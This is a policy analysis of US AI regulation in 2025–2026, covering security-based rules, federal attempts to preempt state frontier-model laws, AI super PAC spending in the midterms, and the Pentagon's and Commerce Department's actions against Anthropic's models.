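A rule that a country makes for its own safety can also protect people elsewhere, an effect known as positive linkage. If American testers persuade a developer to fix a model that gives good advice on making a virus, the fix also protects people in Brazil and China, because the developer sells the same model there. Someone who cares about humanity as a whole can support such rules without sharing their sponsors' nationalism.

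Regulation that delays American releases may also slow China, because some Chinese developers distill American models. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* compares China to a water skier behind an American speedboat, who slows down when the boat does. The comparison is too simple, because Chinese companies also do their own research and could narrow the gap while American companies waited.

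A national-security rule protects everyone if it removes a dangerous capability, but only some people if it restricts who may use that capability. When Commerce barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign companies also lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would protect only the US government, by keeping Chinese open-weight models off federal computers. Security agencies may also want to keep the software flaws they find secret. The US government already has a procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to save for spying, and the NSA would face the same choice over flaws it found with a new model.

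### What a security basis leaves out

Under both parties, security policy tends to give officials more secrecy and discretion than other regulation does. Biden's 2024 memorandum had a classified portion, as Trump's does. CSIS notes that Biden also let an agency's chief AI officer waive safety practices that would cause "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," though the officer had to review every waiver each year. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center dismisses the civil liberties promises in Trump's memorandum as "lip service." Nguyen is more sympathetic to Trump's memorandum but also wants Congress to write the memorandum's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, so that the executive branch doesn't decide alone what the ban means.

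Even very dangerous technology can be regulated under public rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes treating AI somewhat like nuclear material and pathogens. Within six months, civilian, defense and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon inspectors do in weapons factories. The test questions might have to stay classified, but companies would know the rules in advance, and outsiders could see whether officials applied them equally.

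Security rules have more trouble dealing with discrimination, privacy, job losses and consumer harm, partly because of the compute threshold. A program that ranks job applicants can reject people because of their race or age even if its training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The rules also rely on testing before release, which can show whether a model writes working malware but not how many clerks will lose their jobs, because that depends on what employers do with it. The findings of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), name civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" among the things at risk, but pre-release tests by the Energy Department would probably reveal much less about those than about weapons.

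The Biden and Trump administrations also used the word "bias" differently. Sullivan wanted AI systems free of "bias and discrimination," while Trump's memorandum forbids security agencies to use AI that would "embed ideological bias" and does not mention discrimination.

A security law can leave out issues such as hiring software, which Congress can address in another bill. Those omissions matter more when the law would also remove existing protections. The Great American AI Act combines audits of the leading companies with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. It would give Americans federal checks on the most powerful models but could remove state protections against more ordinary harms. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

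## How did competition with China enter the fight over state AI laws?

The three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act is one of a series of attempts at preemption, in which the federal government overrides or blocks state law. Supporters of preemption argue that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones caught up. They have made this case in California, in both houses of Congress, in an executive order and in the 2026 elections.

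### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model's weights, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties.

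Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed." Much of the companies' campaign was about California's economy and open-weight models, whose developers feared liability for what strangers did with them. They mentioned China mainly to warn that if Americans stopped publishing models, the world would build on Chinese ones. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI argued more broadly that frontier models mattered so much to national security and competitiveness that only the federal government should regulate them.

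Wiener replied that Congress had shown no sign of acting, and cited security experts of his own. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defenses against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, both supported the bill.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did as much harm. He did not accept OpenAI's argument about jurisdiction, writing that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national-security implications, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act. Industry pressure may have influenced the veto, but Newsom did not cite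 competition with China as a reason for it.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, which was a short passage in a bill of about a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about it and would have voted no if she had.

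The Senate was using a procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions with little effect on the budget. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the measure as a way to stay ahead of China.

Republican opponents seldom disputed the rivalry with China. They had other objections:

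- Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians. Her state had passed a law against AI imitations of people's voices, and she said Congress should not block such laws before it had passed its own.
- Josh Hawley of Missouri saw the moratorium as a gift to large technology companies.
- Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended the states' right to protect their residents.
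- Greene said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Many senators agreed with Cruz about China, but he still could not find 50 votes.

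### The December 2025 order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November Trump wrote on social media that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, where the security argument should have been strongest, but they gave up in early December. On December 11 Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in which he described the country as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI.

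A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used the order to put pressure on states in other ways:

- **Lawsuits:** The Justice Department had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- **A list of laws:** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws.
- **Funding:** States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.
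- **Federal agencies:** The communications and trade commissions were to consider federal rules or policies that might displace state ones.
- **Legislation:** White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

The order's exceptions cover child safety, data center infrastructure and how states buy and use AI. They address some of the objections that defeated the moratorium, but they apply only to the draft legislation, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

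The order's legal basis was weaker than its language suggested. Trump cited a race with adversaries but did not use any of the emergency or defense powers that such a race might justify. The task force instead has to rely on ordinary constitutional arguments, including the claim that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court made that claim harder to win when it upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pork came from other states. The funding conditions also have a weak legal basis, because when Congress created the broadband program in 2021, it did not make the money depend on a state's AI laws.

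The Justice Department first tested the order in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. The suit challenged a 2024 state law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before the court ruled on whether the original was constitutional. The lawsuit may have contributed to that change, but Colorado's governor and local businesses had wanted to weaken the law since it passed.

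Pressure may work better on states run by Trump's party. In February 2026 the White House told Republican lawmakers in Utah that it opposed a state AI transparency bill, and the bill failed.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York passed laws on frontier models anyway. Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, in September 2025, after a group of experts he had appointed recommended more transparency. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, eight days after Trump's order. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

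| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
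| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state stop the release of a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law.

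The New York and California laws are a poor example of a patchwork. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets California's 15-day deadline, and it can publish one safety framework for both states. The second law adds some paperwork but little delay. The patchwork complaint would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited, or if dozens of states each required their own tests before a release. It is also stronger for companies that sell AI for hiring, insurance or medicine, because state laws on those uses differ more, though few of those companies are competing with China to build the most capable model.

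### The danger of a gap

Opponents of preemption also make a security argument. If Congress blocks state rules on dangerous models without passing its own, AI companies would have no such rules to follow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this case against the moratorium in *The New York Times* in June 2025. He said ten years was far too long when AI was changing so fast, and warned of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop."

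The argument is strongest against the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in exchange, and weaker against a bill that replaces state rules with similar or stricter federal ones. Developers normally sell the same model everywhere, so blocking California's rules would also remove a protection from Texans.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, can't run classified tests or see intelligence about foreign hackers. A state may also be a bad place to keep detailed reports on a model's dangerous abilities. These are good reasons for the federal government to do this work, but they don't justify blocking state laws before it does.

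### From a ban to a bargain

In its March 2026 recommendations for Congress, the White House argued that states should not regulate the development of AI, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Under its proposal, states could still enforce many laws on how people use AI.

The bipartisan draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4 takes a similar approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use. According to Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data and part of another California law, on watermarks. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

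Much of the federal replacement comes from California's SB 53. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It goes further than SB 53 by requiring an audit every six months and allowing fines of $1 million for each day of a violation.

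Some of the details are more lenient. Auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could pass with a higher risk. The auditors would be immune from most lawsuits if a model they had approved caused a catastrophe. State attorneys general could sue developers under the audit rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case. The audit requirement would expire after three years, at about the same time as the limits on the states.

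Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said the draft would turn the minimum standard set by state laws into "a federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts." Trahan defended the draft partly on security grounds, saying AI's threats to national security, safety and workers were "here and growing by the day."

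Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took the frontier rules out of the draft in July and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes narrower preemption, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models. In return, the federal government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order.

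| Attempt | State laws affected | Federal rules offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Laws that officials consider onerous | None, but a promise to draft a bill | In force; cannot repeal state laws |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks and audits | Discussion draft |
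| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic frontier risks | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Sent to two House committees |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty to prevent catastrophes; power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled |

Over 14 months, the sponsors of preemption went from offering no federal rules to offering audits and emergency powers. They needed Democratic votes, especially in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. Fear of the models themselves had also grown since the release of Mythos. The sponsors' own arguments put less emphasis on China. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a statement in which Obernolte promised to keep the United States "the global leader in AI" but did not name a rival.

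### Super PACs and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI rules in 2026. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single federal law that would override state ones. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The other network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

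Groups that wanted stricter rules spent more on candidates than the industry's side did. Gage, who directs a progressive advocacy group, puts the figures at $44.4 million and $27.9 million. Another tracker, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), gives a slightly higher total of $79 million across 68 seats. Both sides also spent money on state elections, whose winners will write the next state AI laws. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) covers some of those races.

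Leading the Future chose Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Its leaders said laws like his would make it easier for China to win the AI race. But one of the network's advertisements attacked Bores over immigration enforcement, citing work by his former employer, Palantir. The network evidently thought immigration would sway Democratic primary voters more than China would. It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores but did not get a candidate who opposed regulation.

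In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. At least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Gage counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost, in Montana and North Carolina. Most of its winners had safe seats. A group can build an impressive record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows for the cryptocurrency industry, which uses the same tactic.

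The Democrats Public First backed generally won, and its Republicans mostly lost. The winners included Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will succeed the retiring Pelosi in her San Francisco district. Two groups further to the left opposed a total of ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage warns that most of these candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for their party, so it is hard to tell how much the spending affected the results.

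In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. But people who name a factor may have voted the same way without it, and the question combined AI with data centers, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. Hashim argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not decide most people's votes. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), Chow gives more weight to anger over data centers. The election was a defeat for the politicians most committed to preemption, but voters were not choosing between state laws and a lead over China.

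The election result makes a broad override of state laws unlikely in the next Congress. Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that it upended Republican plans to override state AI and privacy laws. Hashim expects a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. That forecast depends on Trump signing the bill or enough Republicans joining Democrats to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also sees a better chance of a federal standard but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

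### What did the China argument add?

The fight over state data privacy laws went much the same way as the one over state AI laws, though China was never central to it. After California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, technology companies asked Congress for a single national standard. Bipartisan bills in 2022 and 2024 both stalled, partly because Californians did not want a weaker federal law to replace theirs. Industry opposition to state laws and states' defense of them are therefore enough to explain most of what has happened to AI preemption in Congress.

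The China argument probably had more effect on the president. Republicans have traditionally defended the states against Washington, and competition with a foreign rival gave Trump a reason to make an exception. No president ever created a special team of lawyers to challenge state privacy laws, as Trump did for AI laws. But Trump had other reasons. Some of his supporters in the technology industry wanted the order, and he complained in it that Colorado's law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently.

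National security also gave supporters of preemption a basis for dividing authority, with the federal government regulating the development of powerful models and the states regulating many of their uses. That division is easier to defend than a ban on nearly all state AI laws, and Democrats such as Trahan have been willing to negotiate over it.

The administration's choice of cases fits the China argument poorly. The Justice Department began with Colorado's law on discrimination in hiring and lending decisions, which has little to do with whether American models stay ahead of Chinese ones. It may have joined that case because it was the first suitable lawsuit a company filed. But if the aim was to protect America's lead, the obvious target was SB 53, which applies to the companies building the most capable models and had been in force since January 2026.

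## What did the government do when frontier models became a security concern in 2026?

In 2026 the Trump administration refused to require licenses or tests for frontier models, but it twice used national-security powers against one developer, Anthropic. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company shut them down worldwide to comply. Between these actions, Trump rejected and then signed an order that created only voluntary reviews.

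### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and until early 2026 it provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

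According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. The two sides could disagree even if the Pentagon planned nothing illegal, because the law may permit uses that Anthropic's terms did not.

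On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the company's supply-chain risk designation on X. Hegseth also barred military contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). Neither man cited a legal basis, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). The following week the Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, each based on a different procurement law.

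A defense official told reporters that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command," according to Transport Topics. The concern is reasonable, since a commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker won't forbid its use during an operation. But the Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from another supplier. The designation, which the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies.

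Because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the broader measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. The *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) finds that officials violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company and denied it a fair process. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

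The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic had also called this designation arbitrary and unconstitutional, so the difference between the two laws may not fully explain why the courts ruled differently.

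The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Lin had already accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found the wider punishment illegal. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision, and Anthropic said it was considering further review of the appeals court's ruling.

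### Mythos and the May draft

While the lawsuits continued, officials developed a separate worry about Anthropic's technology. In April the company limited Mythos to selected users because of its hacking ability, though no federal law required it to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials who wanted Trump to sign the resulting order on voluntary reviews, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

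When Trump called off the signing on May 21, he said he thought the order "could have been a blocker," according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks had warned him about losing the lead to China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with him in the hours before the planned signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of Axios' sources said Trump delayed the signing mainly because he "just hates regulation." Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions reports that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

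All of these explanations could be true. A president who already disliked regulation would not have needed much persuading, so the episode is weak evidence that fear of China changed Trump's mind. The China argument did give him a reason he could state in public.

The draft also had practical problems. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws that the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies normally handle. The source also asked whether companies could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days for their own testing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. With 90-day reviews, the government would have been examining about six models at a time. With 30-day reviews, the average would have been two.

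Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on May 26 that, without an orderly process, the White House would have to improvise when a dangerous model appeared. They called this "a recipe for overreach." The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days later.

### What Trump signed on June 2

Most of the signed order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with the government's own defenses. Agencies had to strengthen their networks and hire more cybersecurity staff. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking.

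The section on frontier models sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models."
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as utilities can strengthen their defenses early.

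Only two changes from the draft matter much, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm:

| | May draft | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the secretary, through that director |
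| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director | NSA director |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorized | Not authorized |

Some companies had wanted the government to have only 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, said Sacks might have won the battle by delaying the order but had "lost the war when practically the same document was signed."

The text covers less than much of the discussion about it suggests. The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer. The tests cover only hacking, so being unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not make a model qualify.

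The order's disclaimer about licensing is also narrow. It states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. It doesn't forbid licensing under other laws, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce could therefore require Anthropic to get an export license ten days later without violating the order.

Critics attacked the order from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "fiction" and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain more control over AI. Events that month partly supported Thierer's view, although the officials relied on a different law.

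### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organizations. Outside researchers then reported a weakness in the safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

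Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks publicly defended the decision. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious weakness, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model.

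Three weeks earlier, Sacks had opposed even a voluntary review because it might slow American companies. Opposing a general review is consistent with wanting to stop a specific danger, but the letter interrupted the use of a leading American model far more than the review would have.

Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said other public models could do what the researchers had shown. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. It said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

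The public can't easily check either account. Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's opinion accurately, the department's experts thought more highly of the safeguards than its secretary had.

Some people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth added to the suspicion when he celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Lin's August ruling also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute.

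There is also evidence against the theory. The complaint came from outside the government, and a different department acted on it. Commerce officials met Anthropic's technical staff the next Monday and lifted all the controls within 18 days, a short time if the controls were meant as punishment. The government had also put one of OpenAI's models through reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Hostility to Anthropic may have made officials less patient, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was their main reason.

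On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard the department had used, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem (Members of Congress, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also cited a statute that they said required Commerce to consult other agencies and give public notice before identifying an emerging technology for control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

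### Is using a model an export?

If a company sends a model's weights abroad, it has clearly sent the technology abroad. But someone who uses Fable from Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets back an answer, without ever receiving the weights.

Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce's case therefore depends partly on whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing its technology.

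Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply is that distillation could let a rival imitate a model without having its weights. But engineers can also reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs.

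Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. This theory would support limits on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use, since most answers are harmless. To justify the full ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

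The letter had other legal weaknesses. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, so Congress may not have thought existing law reached this far. When BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in November, it did so by requiring licenses to ship the chips to data centers, which let it avoid claiming that renting a computer is an export.

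Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in federal court on June 23. It argued that no statute gave Commerce this power and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against Trump's emergency tariffs. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which may give a court reason to dismiss the case without deciding whether the order was legal. If it does, Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer with that question unresolved.

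### Officials choose who gets access

The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Anthropic had decided in April to limit access to Mythos, but now its customers needed Lutnick's approval.

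Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos to more American and foreign partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government before doing so. Press reports in July described officials still deciding who would get access to advanced models after the legal order had ended.

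Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for tests and research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. The company said it was building on nearly two years of cooperation, so it might have agreed to much of this anyway. But a company whose newest products depend on a secretary's permission would find it hard to refuse a voluntary request, and Lutnick had cited Anthropic's commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" when he first eased the controls.

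The June 2 order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the voluntary process. Officials finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Some secrecy was unavoidable, because the order classified the tests, and publishing the exact questions could help attackers or let developers train their models for the tests. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on how long a review takes, who sees the results and how a developer can dispute them.

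Trump was no more willing to regulate after the summer. In September, when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, he rejected it and again argued that the United States needed to win. In November BIS formally deleted the export category for model weights, which left company-specific letters as the most obvious way to control a model under export law. By early December Congress had passed none of its bills on testing or shutting down frontier models.

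### Why refuse rules and use emergency powers?

The administration refused formal rules in the name of competition, then used informal and emergency powers in the name of security. The tools differed in what they asked of a company and how much the company could know in advance:

| | Supply-chain designation | June 2 order | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company refuse? | No | Yes | No |
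| Standard | Supply-chain risk under two procurement laws | Classified tests of hacking ability | No technical standard given |
| Aimed at | One company | Any developer that takes part | Two models from one company |
| Way to challenge it | Lawsuits | Decline to take part | Negotiation, a license application or a lawsuit |

Concern about the American lead did not restrain the administration consistently. In May Trump would not risk a voluntary review, though a developer could have run it alongside its other work. In June his commerce secretary cut off all users of a leading model for 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem. The ban could also have slowed work on the models' successors, which a review before release need not do.

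Politics helps explain the difference. A general rule gives every large developer a reason to call the White House, as several technology leaders did in May. An order against one developer leaves its competitors free to sell their own models, and some may gain customers. Emergency powers are also faster to use. Lutnick's letter came at the end of what Rasser describes as a 24-hour scramble, while the voluntary framework took months.

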